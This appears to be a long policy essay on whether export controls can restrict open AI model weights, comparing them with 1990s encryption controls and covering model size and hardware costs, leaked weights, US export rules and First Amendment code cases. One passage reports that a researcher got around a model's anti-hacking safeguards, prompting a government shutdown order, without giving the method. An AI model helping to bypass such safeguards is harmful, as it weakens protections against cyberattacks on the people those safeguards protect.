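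Two months later a larger group of researchers published Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which two computers use to agree on a secret key over an open line. This time the flaw was in TLS itself. Many servers also shared the same 512-bit prime, so after about a week of advance calculation an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute. Around 8% of the million most popular websites were at risk.

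Browser makers responded by refusing such short keys. It is unclear whether criminals ever used either attack widely, but cleaning up after a policy that had ended 15 years earlier was still expensive. The weak versions exposed Americans as well as the foreign customers for whom companies had built them.

### Why the controls collapsed

The controls lasted for eight and a half years after PGP appeared on the internet in June 1991, so the ease of copying software doesn't by itself explain why they failed. They also remained in place after foreign companies were selling 656 encryption products by the end of 1997. Both facts made the policy look futile, and Zimmermann had shown with PGP how cheaply strong encryption could be written from published research. But the government could tolerate that appearance as long as the big American companies still shipped weak products.

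Commercial pressure is probably the main reason that the rules changed when they did, and the companies' best argument was that foreign suppliers also sold encryption. In 1950 an export ban on encryption cost American business very little, because there were few foreign customers. By the late 1990s companies wanted to sell software and run shops and banks over the internet, all of which needed encryption, and they could give Congress the names of customers they were losing to foreign competitors like Brokat. Diffie and Landau add that Gore was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support.

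Litigation also gave the administration a good reason to relax the controls, though it had others. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish encryption code online, and won in a district court and then before an appeals panel. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that it could rehear the case, and the new rules let the government ask for the case to be declared moot. The government thus avoided a possible Supreme Court ruling against any controls on source code.

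The government also needed encryption for its own defence. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but that would hardly work if export rules discouraged companies from making it secure. Support for the controls also weakened inside the intelligence agencies. To win over the public, officials had justified the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, and their proposals came to suit police with court orders more than agencies that wanted to intercept foreign communications in bulk.

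Europe made it harder for the United States to return to the old rules. In 1998 the administration had persuaded 32 other countries to accept a common 64-bit limit on mass-market encryption. Then reports about Echelon, an American and British interception network, convinced many Europeans that the United States was spying on their companies. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and close trading partners, and the United States matched the change within weeks.

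A few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress joined him, and he soon dropped the idea.

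## Do the lessons of cryptography and software carry over to model weights?

Many writers on open-weight models treat the fight over encryption as a preview of what will happen to AI controls. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that knowledge of cryptography spread through academic papers and open-source software until the controls failed, and they think open-weight models raise the same problem in a new form. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, likens open weights to encryption rather than to centrifuges, and doubts that any one country can contain files so easy to copy. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the encryption controls when they argue against restricting AI.

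*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper on military uses of AI, is more guarded. It says that AI poses many of the same problems as earlier technologies along with some of its own, and that export controls would have to pay close attention to training data. Encryption software has no equivalent of training data.

The table compares encryption software in the 1990s with the weights of a leading model today. The last column shows how each difference affects a government that wants to control release.

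| Feature | Encryption software | Model weights | Control of weights is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of creation | one programmer's time | tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for the final run | easier |
| Possible creators | any good programmer | roughly a dozen companies at the frontier | easier |
| Rebuilding by volunteers | possible from published research | possible only well below the frontier | easier |
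| Size of the file | fits on a floppy disk | 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3 | slightly easier |
| Hardware needed to use it | any personal computer | 64 or more chips recommended for K3 | easier, but less so over time |
| Obsolescence | decades | months to a few years | easier, because a delay covers more of the useful life |
| Availability abroad | 656 products by the end of 1997 | a few Chinese developers, close to the frontier | about as hard |
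| Usefulness to defenders | almost entirely defensive | useful for attack and defence | easier to justify |

Most rows favour the government, but they don't all matter equally. The first three help only until somebody publishes.

### Making a model

Phil Zimmermann could write PGP by himself because the mathematics was public, and a program is a set of instructions for carrying it out. Model weights are harder to reproduce from public knowledge. Moonshot published a technical report with Kimi K3 that, according to 华尔街见闻, contains the recipe for training a model of that size. Anyone following it would still need a thousand chips or more.

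Volunteers have trained large models, but only with a sponsor. In 2022, BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, released BLOOM, a model about as large as GPT-3, which had come out two years earlier. The French government gave them about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer. Training K3 on 10 trillion tokens, which is probably an underestimate, would take about 16 times as much compute as training BLOOM did.

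Knowledge of how to train models can also move abroad with the people who have it. Woodward and Rogoyski think this weakens controls over time, because experts go wherever the pay and the computers are best. They cite a Stanford estimate that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

### Copying K3 and running it

Copying the finished weights takes a few hours. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at four bits each they take up

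2.8 × 10^12 × 4 / 8 = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second carries 125 million bytes per second, so it would move the file in about 3.1 hours.

Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (2026) found in *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* that the actual download was 1.56 terabytes, split into 96 files. That adds less than half an hour to the transfer.

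K3's weights fit on a portable drive, so their size is not much of an obstacle to exporting them, but it does rule out exporting them on paper. In the 1990s, Zimmermann's company printed PGP's source code on 6,000 pages and had it scanned in Norway. K3 would fill about a billion pages if printed as hexadecimal digits, 3,000 to a page.

Running K3 is much harder than copying it. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (chips such as the H100) with fast connections between them. At the $2 an hour assumed earlier, 64 chips would cost $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million a year. A spy agency or a large criminal group could afford that. Someone who needed the model for only a week would pay about $21,500.

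The chips are necessary because the whole model has to stay in memory. K3 has 896 separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and picks 16 of them for each token. The next token may need a different 16, so the computer has to keep all 896 in memory. Just holding the 1.56 terabytes of weights would take 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Companies add more to serve many users at once.

Someone with only one user to serve can manage with less. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, which at four bits each come to 52 gigabytes. The computer has to read roughly that much for every token it produces, so

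tokens per second ≈ gigabytes read per second / 52

A solid-state drive that reads 7 gigabytes per second would therefore produce one token about every seven seconds. Ordinary memory is many times faster. *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s* (Downing, 2026) describes a hobbyist who ran K3 at 3.11 tokens per second on a home server with two consumer graphics cards and a large amount of server memory of the kind sold second-hand.

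At that speed a 500-word answer takes three or four minutes, which is tolerable. A million-token task would take nearly four days, so a home server is a poor tool for a long hacking attempt. The free program *deltafin*, by gavamedia, runs K3 on a single Mac by downloading experts as they are needed and keeping them on disk.

Export controls on chips may limit who can train a large model, but they don't necessarily stop people from running or adapting one whose weights are available, according to *Self-Destructing Models* (2022). Huawei announced that its Ascend chips supported Kimi K3 from the day of its release (IT之家, *华为官宣昇腾0day支持Kimi K3的训练适配及推理部署*, 2026), so Chinese users may not need American chips to use it.

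### How compression weakens the hardware barrier

The simplest way to shrink a model is quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. K3 would take 5.56 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, the format developers often use in training. Moonshot's four-bit version is less than a third of that size, and others can compress the published files further.

Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, measures the damage from compression by how often the compressed model's top choice for the next token matches the original's. These figures are Unsloth's own, except for the K3 file size and the original Qwen size, which are calculated from the percentages it gives.

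| Model | Original size | Compressed size | Matching top choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | about 590 GB | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 TB | 223 GB | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | about 56 GB | 6.2 GB | 72% |

Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4* recommends a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory for the compressed version of that trillion-parameter model. The compressed Qwen model would fit on an ordinary laptop. Unsloth warns that a match on one token is a weak guide to real use, because small differences add up over a long answer. A compressed K3 might therefore be much worse at a 32-step network attack than one would expect from the 78.9% figure.

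Developers can also derive a smaller model from a large one. DeepSeek did this with R1, and 爱范儿 points out that most people who said they were running R1 at home were really running one of these smaller models. Moonshot published no small versions of K3, but anyone with the weights and enough chips can make one. Nvidia compressed a larger model to make Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which needs an estimated 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, according to Unsloth's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*.

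Smaller models lose some ability, as the models distilled from R1 did, but they keep improving. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The hardware barrier therefore delays wide private use of a capability more than it prevents that use, and it barely slows a well-funded group.

### Whom the controls have to stop

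The encryption controls had an easier goal than controls on dangerous weights would have. The NSA could tolerate a few thousand PGP enthusiasts as long as the large companies complied. Most users of an open model are harmless, but a government worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons needs to stop the few who aren't, and they have no reason to buy from a company that follows the rules.

If the aim is to slow a rival economy or army, the old approach makes more sense. A rival would need to use the models on a large scale, through companies that governments can identify. But it would also have the chips and engineers to run any weights that got out.

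Another difference is that encryption protects its users and is not a means of attack, so the American controls on it left Americans less secure. A model that finds security holes, however, can help attackers as well as defenders.

*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* (2024) reports the argument, borrowed from open-source software, that public scrutiny of weights lets people find and repair flaws quickly. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe had already questioned such comparisons in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because a patch can follow, but warned against assuming the same of AI research. Some weaknesses that AI could exploit, such as people's tendency to believe convincing fakes, can't be fixed with a patch.

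Their objection is strongest for biology and persuasion, and weaker for hacking, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix security holes. Defenders could also do this with a closed model, but only while the government that controls access to it lets them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country cut off from the best models would be like an underfunded organisation with old computers, facing better-equipped attackers without matching defences.

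### When files were meant to stay restricted

In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, posted DeCSS, a program he had developed with two anonymous collaborators. It removed the 40-bit encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued several people who had put the program on their websites, and on 20 January 2000 a federal judge in New York ordered the defendants to take it down.

One of them, the hacker magazine *2600*, removed the program but kept a list of links to other sites that offered it. By July the list had grown to nearly 500. In August the judge banned the links as well, and an appeals court upheld the order the next year. People printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem, and in 2001 two programmers at MIT wrote their own DVD-decryption program in 472 bytes.

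The orders did work against companies. In 2004 a court stopped 321 Studios from selling its popular DVD-copying software, and the firm closed within months. The film studios could keep such programs out of shops, but people who were willing to look for them could still get them.

OpenAI's GPT-2 was a test of holding weights back before anyone outside the company had them. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a model with 1.5 billion parameters but published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

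On 20 August OpenAI said that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 without its weights, and that none had publicly released a full-size model. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, published one. They had trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing that Google gave them.

The staged release kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. OpenAI reported in November seeing no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay helped or that the model was never very dangerous.

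The weights of Meta's LLaMA spread much faster. Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023, and by 3 March someone had posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The download, about 220 gigabytes for four sizes of model, used BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that compressed the smallest model's weights to four bits each and ran the model on a laptop. Three days later Stanford researchers announced that they had turned that model into a chatbot for less than $600.

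Meta sent takedown requests, and GitHub removed a tool that automated the download. The takedowns had some effect on people who cared about the licence. Vicuna's developers, for example, published only the differences between their chatbot's weights and Meta's, so users had to get Meta's weights elsewhere. But the torrent stayed up, and in July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use.

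On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Three days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an old Mistral model. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but did not demand that the file be removed. The leaked copy was compressed, but users soon converted it back to a format they could fine-tune.

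### Does control before publication work?

In both the LLaMA and the Mistral case, the developer had already given the file to outsiders. As of December 2025, no theft of weights that developers kept on their own servers had been publicly confirmed. This supports the strongest objection to the encryption analogy, which is that the government could not have known Zimmermann was writing PGP, but it knows who trains frontier models and can speak to them months before a release.

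The usual reply is that one willing producer is enough. Suppose that n developers have a capability and that each has a probability p of publishing it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 12 developers each have an independent 10% chance of publishing their model weights, the chance that at least one does is 72%. If the United States could stop five of them from publishing, the chance would still be 52%. With all 12 free to choose, each would have to be less than 1% likely to publish to bring the overall chance below 10%.

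Real developers don't decide independently, because one government can restrain several of them at once and one company's release can prompt another's. The 10% figure is also far too low for 2026, when Moonshot and Zhipu routinely published their strongest models. GPT-2 shows the same weakness on a small scale, since several groups held back but one group's release was enough to undo their restraint.

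But the reply is weaker for weights than it was for encryption. PGP was as strong as anything the large companies could sell, while a developer that trails the leaders and is willing to publish can release only its own less capable models. Most measured lags are between three and eight months, so controls on the leaders can delay the open release of equally capable models by about that long.

Encryption software also had to be developed and published only once. PGP's method of scrambling messages stayed useful for decades, but a model falls behind within a year or so, and somebody then has to pay to train the next one. If Moonshot and its rivals stopped publishing weights, people would still have K3 but no open model to match later closed ones. Fine-tuning could improve the old weights, though probably not indefinitely.

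However, restricting access to a technology can lead others to build their own, even when it is very expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Other powers responded by spending tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. China built BeiDou, Russia revived GLONASS, and Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States.

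## What do American export rules say about published weights?

One section of the Export Administration Regulations currently lets American companies publish their model weights without an export licence. The Commerce Department wrote these regulations and can change them. It has already narrowed that section for encryption and for files used to print guns, and in June 2026 it restricted two AI models by sending a letter to one company.

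### When weights count as published

A licence requirement can apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". Section 734.7 excludes most published technology and software from that category. The current text is *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

1. The weights must be technology or software. The exclusion covers both, so it doesn't matter which of the two they are.
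2. They must be unclassified, so posting a military secret doesn't free it.
3. They must be available to the public without restrictions on passing them on.
4. They must not fall under the exceptions for encryption software and gun files.

Weights that pass this test are outside the EAR, so those rules don't stop anyone from sending them to any country, including China. Separate sanctions laws may still apply. The section's examples of publication include open libraries, conferences that anyone interested can attend, and "posting on the Internet on sites available to the public". An upload to Hugging Face normally qualifies. The developer doesn't have to ask permission or notify anyone.

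Some releases may not meet the condition about passing the weights on. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, and that would not have counted as publication. Moonshot's release is harder to classify because it requires large hosting companies to sign a contract, but this mainly limits commercial use, and anyone can still download the file. It is also unclear whether leaked weights count as published, since the text doesn't specify who has to make them available.

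### The exception for gun files

Commerce could write an exception for weights, and it has a recent precedent. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department, which then controlled exports of most guns, told the group to remove the files while it decided whether the munitions rules covered them. The group complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

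Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and the courts refused to let it repost the files while the case continued. In June 2018 the Trump administration settled and agreed to allow publication. Several states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan on 31 July.

Meanwhile, the administration was moving most civilian guns from the State Department's list to Commerce's. The ordinary published exclusion would have freed gun files from control as soon as someone posted them. In January 2020 Commerce therefore added paragraph (c) to § 734.7. It keeps a file subject to the EAR if someone posts it online in a format "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or similar machine to produce a gun, or a gun's frame or receiver. The states challenged this move too, and the files came under Commerce's control only in 2021, after an appeals court ruled for the government.

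The exception is narrow and doesn't cover printed books, or drawings that someone would have to convert before a machine could use them. It led Defense Distributed to start offering its files to vetted customers in the United States. But copies of the Liberator files are still easy to find, and in 2020 a designer in Germany released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that needs no commercial gun parts and that rebels in Myanmar have built.

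A similar exception for weights would probably work better, at least against American releases. A hobbyist can design a gun but can't train a frontier model, so the rule would apply mostly to a few large companies with a lot to lose by breaking it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's one attempt at a general control on model weights deliberately exempted published weights. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule tightened controls on exporting advanced chips and created a new entry on the export control list, ECCN 4E091, for model weights.

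The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Exporting such weights to any country would need a licence, and LexBlog reports that BIS intended to review applications with a presumption of denial. However, companies based in the United States and 18 listed partners, such as Japan and Germany, could receive the weights without a licence under certain conditions.

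AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the amendments, includes strict security standards for data centres that store controlled weights outside the partner countries. The server rooms could not have windows. The operator had to limit how fast data could leave through every interface that gave access to the weights, and add extra protection to any interface through which the whole file could leak in six months. A file the size of Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes, would leak in that time at a steady rate of only about 99 kilobytes per second.

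Yet the same standards end with an exemption under which they could not "prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An American company would have needed a licence to send its closed weights to a customer in India, but could have published them worldwide without one.

The rule also applied to some foreign developers. If a company abroad used controlled American chips to train a closed model above the threshold, the weights became subject to the EAR. The company could remove the restriction by publishing the weights.

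### How an open release would shrink the controlled class

A closed model above 10^26 operations was not always controlled. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the rule left out any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model. If training compute is the measure of power, as it was for the basic threshold, BIS would control a closed model when

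C > max(10^26, C_open)

where C is the compute used to train the closed model and C_open is the compute used to train the most advanced open one. The table applies this to four invented closed models as stronger open models appear.

| Closed model | Training compute | Best open model: 3 × 10^25 | Best open model: 4 × 10^26 | Best open model: 7 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10^25 | free | free | free |
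| B | 1.5 × 10^26 | controlled | free | free |
| C | 3 × 10^26 | controlled | free | free |
| D | 6 × 10^26 | controlled | controlled | free |

One company could therefore end the controls on all its competitors' existing models by publishing a large enough model. The rationale is foreign availability. Stopping a customer abroad from getting a closed model achieves little when the customer can download a better one.

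How one measures power matters a great deal, though. If Moonshot trained K3 on 50 trillion tokens, a generous assumption, the model used about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. That is less than a third of the threshold, so on a compute measure its release would not have lifted controls on any other model. On a performance measure, it would probably have lifted them on xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 used 16 times as much compute as K3 but was not markedly better than GPT-5, which Moonshot's earlier K2.6 had already overtaken on Epoch AI's index. The two measures will give different results more often if software improves faster.

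### Why the government left open weights out

BIS's reasons for controlling closed weights seem at first to apply even more strongly to open ones. The agency cited assessments that advanced models could help people without specialist training build chemical or biological weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks. It also warned that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". The same is true of published weights.

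BIS justified the exclusion by citing its general practice and a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency. The report resulted from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. According to the Federal Register's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, the order directed Commerce to consult the public on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, and on how to regulate them.

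NTIA looked at the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the danger they add beyond what closed models, search engines and other tools already make possible. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against set indicators, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

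This was a judgement about the models of 2024. Two years later, Zhipu published a model that could build complete exploits, and NTIA's method might now give a different answer. Another reason for the exclusion, according to Reddie, is that nobody can practically contain weights after publication. That is a good argument against licensing the export of files that are already public, but it doesn't settle what a government should do before they are published.

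### The rule that never took effect in practice

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule. According to Harvard Law Review, the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation".

The entry for weights, 4E091, may still be in the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) put a formal rescission on its regulatory agenda, but in June 2026 both Reddie and Mayer Brown still described the policy as non-enforcement. If BIS never completed the repeal, it could start enforcing 4E091 again. Publishing weights would still be exempt unless BIS also rewrote the entry.

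The new administration publicly favored open weights. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said in August 2025 that Washington had been debating a ban on them a year earlier. He suggested that the government now opposed such controls.

### The letters of June 2026

The administration's first control on an AI model applied to a closed model. Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to a limited group that included cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government. It then released Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards against misuse for hacking. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes Fable 5 as essentially Mythos with some changes.

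A researcher at Amazon found a way around those safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told senior officials about it. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's, which differ on how serious the problem was.

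On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting Mythos 5 or Fable 5 or making either available to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models such as GPT-5.5 could also find. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

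On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. CEPA, a think tank, says the government lifted the whole ban after several weeks of uncertainty, and argues that the shutdown had hurt the people defending computer systems.

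### Was access to the models an export?

Lifting the ban did not settle whether Commerce had the power to impose it. The letter cited two legal grounds. The first, the Export Control Reform Act, is the law behind the EAR and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a section of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the worry about those services has some factual basis, but knows of no precedent for applying the section to every foreigner.

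Both grounds assume that something crosses a border or reaches a foreign person. BIS's 2014 opinion that using cloud software is not an export followed two similar ones, from 2009 and 2011, according to Mayer Brown. All three were still on BIS's website when the letter arrived. BIS had also said in the Diffusion Rule that it was placing no new restrictions on access through apps and programming interfaces. The House seemed to share this view, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act partly to give BIS a power it was thought to lack.

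The Harvard Law Review essay also answers the argument that users could copy a model's abilities by distillation. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, so it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly. But this comparison works only for foreigners inside the country, because sending object code abroad is an export.

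Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The EAR define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer containing attack code might itself be technology. Just Security argues more broadly that frontier models can probably generate information that the EAR or the munitions rules control. But most of Fable's answers contain no such information. To justify blocking every answer, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous ones. The letter also didn't identify any controlled items that the models would help someone build.

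### Could a similar letter stop an open release?

An open-weight developer would have a weaker case than Anthropic on this point, because it plans to release the weights themselves, which Rozenshtein calls "the cleanest fit" for export control law.

Suppose an American company announces that it will publish a frontier model next week. The weights are still on its servers, so the exclusion for published material does not yet apply. Commerce could send the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person receives the weights. The military-intelligence ground would fit quite well, since Chinese and Russian agencies could download the weights once they were public. Uploading them to a public website would then seem to violate that requirement.

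The company could reply that the upload itself puts the weights outside the EAR, so there is no licence requirement to break. The wording of § 734.7 gives this some support, because it doesn't require the publisher to have permission, and Commerce wrote explicit exceptions when it wanted encryption software and gun files to stay controlled after publication. The government would probably answer that the weights were still subject to the EAR when the upload began. The company's reading would let anyone remove a licence requirement by publishing the controlled material without a licence.

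The Harvard essay calls the published exclusion "a plausible out" even for Anthropic, but that argument is weak because the public could use Fable but could not obtain the model itself. The argument is much stronger for open weights, though few companies would want to test it. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A large company that received such a letter would probably delay the release and go to court, which would give the government what it wanted for a while.

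The June letters named one company and two models, so they did not create a general duty to seek approval. Other American developers can still publish weights without approval.

### What Commerce could do without Congress

A letter is the quickest option because BIS can send one without publishing a proposal or inviting comments, and it takes effect immediately. But BIS has to know about the release in advance, and the company can argue that the exclusion for published information overrides the letter.

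Commerce could remove that argument by adding weights above some threshold to the exceptions in § 734.7, as it did with gun files. This would only keep the weights subject to the EAR, so Commerce would also need a rule requiring a licence to export them. It could remove the exclusion for open models from 4E091, or use the temporary classification 0Y521, which Mayer Brown suggests as a way to set common technical limits for all developers. BIS used that classification in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images.

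Such rules can also take effect quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of them from the usual requirement to consult the public first. The Diffusion Rule formally took effect two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, and public comments were to come afterward. Courts could still strike down a new rule, especially on First Amendment grounds.

Commerce also couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. It couldn't use export law to stop one American from giving weights to another, so a company might still distribute them to verified Americans, as Defense Distributed does with gun files. Just Security objects that checking every user would destroy what makes a model open and do little about misuse inside the country. Commerce would struggle to reach a Chinese developer that published its weights from China. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and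 Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints".

The government has shown little sign of wanting to use these powers against open releases. In mid-August 2026, two months after the first letter to Anthropic, § 734.7 still had no exception for weights and had not been amended since April 2024. The rule BIS issued in November concerned remote access to chips. Even the administration's voluntary review of new models covers only closed ones, according to Tech Brew.

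## Would a ban on publishing weights survive the First Amendment?

Any rule that stopped an American company from publishing its weights could be challenged in court, because publishing them may count as speech. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and in the 1990s several people used it to challenge the controls on encryption code. No court has decided whether it protects model weights. The encryption cases suggest that a narrow licensing rule with firm deadlines would probably survive. A flat ban, or a letter like the ones Anthropic received, would be harder to defend.

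### How courts test a limit on speech

The First Amendment protects speech far more than conduct, but an act can be both. In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction two years later because the government had practical reasons to make people keep their cards. Courts now apply the test from that case, a form of intermediate scrutiny, to laws that affect speech but have another purpose. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict speech much more than that interest requires.

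Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that singles out speech for its content, so the government needs a compelling reason and has to tailor the law narrowly to it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements. A ban on televising any public service announcement after 10 p.m. would get only intermediate scrutiny, because it applies regardless of content.

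Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government would have to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

Requiring a licence to publish is also a prior restraint, though courts sometimes accept one. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, set the conditions. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. Officials also can't have unlimited discretion over whom they refuse.

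### What the code cases decided

The government won the first ruling on encryption code. In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked to export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but refused a floppy disk containing the same code. Karn sued, and a district judge in Washington ruled against him in 1996. The judge assumed that the code was speech, but found that the government was regulating what the disk could do and that the rule passed intermediate scrutiny. After encryption moved to the Commerce Department's list, an appeals court sent the case back without ruling on the First Amendment question.

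Daniel Bernstein did better with Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. In May 1999, two of three Ninth Circuit judges sided with him in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. They found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that source code can also control a computer, but the majority rejected the idea that "even one drop" of function removes constitutional protection.

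The judges then found that the licensing system failed the *Freedman* test. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and no court could review a refusal. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline.

In the ruling, the judges expressed no opinion on object code, the form of a program that computers execute. They also left open whether national security could justify a prior restraint, because the government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would cause immediate danger. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but that group never ruled.

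Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Commerce let him export a printed textbook chapter but told him that an electronic copy containing controlled code would need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that a court should consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them. The court didn't decide whether the encryption rules met that test, and sent the case back because Commerce had just rewritten them.

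The clearest ruling in favour of regulation came in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), a case film studios brought against the magazine *2600*. The Second Circuit accepted that computer programs can be speech but upheld the order against posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. The law behind the order applied to DeCSS because the program broke copy protection, regardless of any ideas its code might express.

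| Case | Ruling | Whom it binds today |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (1996) | Export rule upheld, assuming code is speech | nobody |
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Source code is speech, and the licensing system is unlawful | nobody, because the court withdrew it |
| *Junger* (2000) | Source code is speech, but no ruling on the export rules | federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee |
| *Corley* (2001) | Code can be speech, but government may regulate its function | federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont |

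Judges elsewhere can still find any of these opinions persuasive. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based, is in the Ninth Circuit, whose most famous opinion on code was withdrawn. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech.

Later courts have mostly followed the approach in *Corley*. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which an engineer faced charges of illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. The engineer argued that code is speech, but the district court let the prosecution continue.

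### The case that weights are not speech

All four cases concerned programs that people had written and other people could read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because they mainly control what a machine does. He compares the Python code for a tiny model with a list of its weights. A beginner can follow the code, but even an expert can't tell what the numbers mean without running the model or analysing it by computer.

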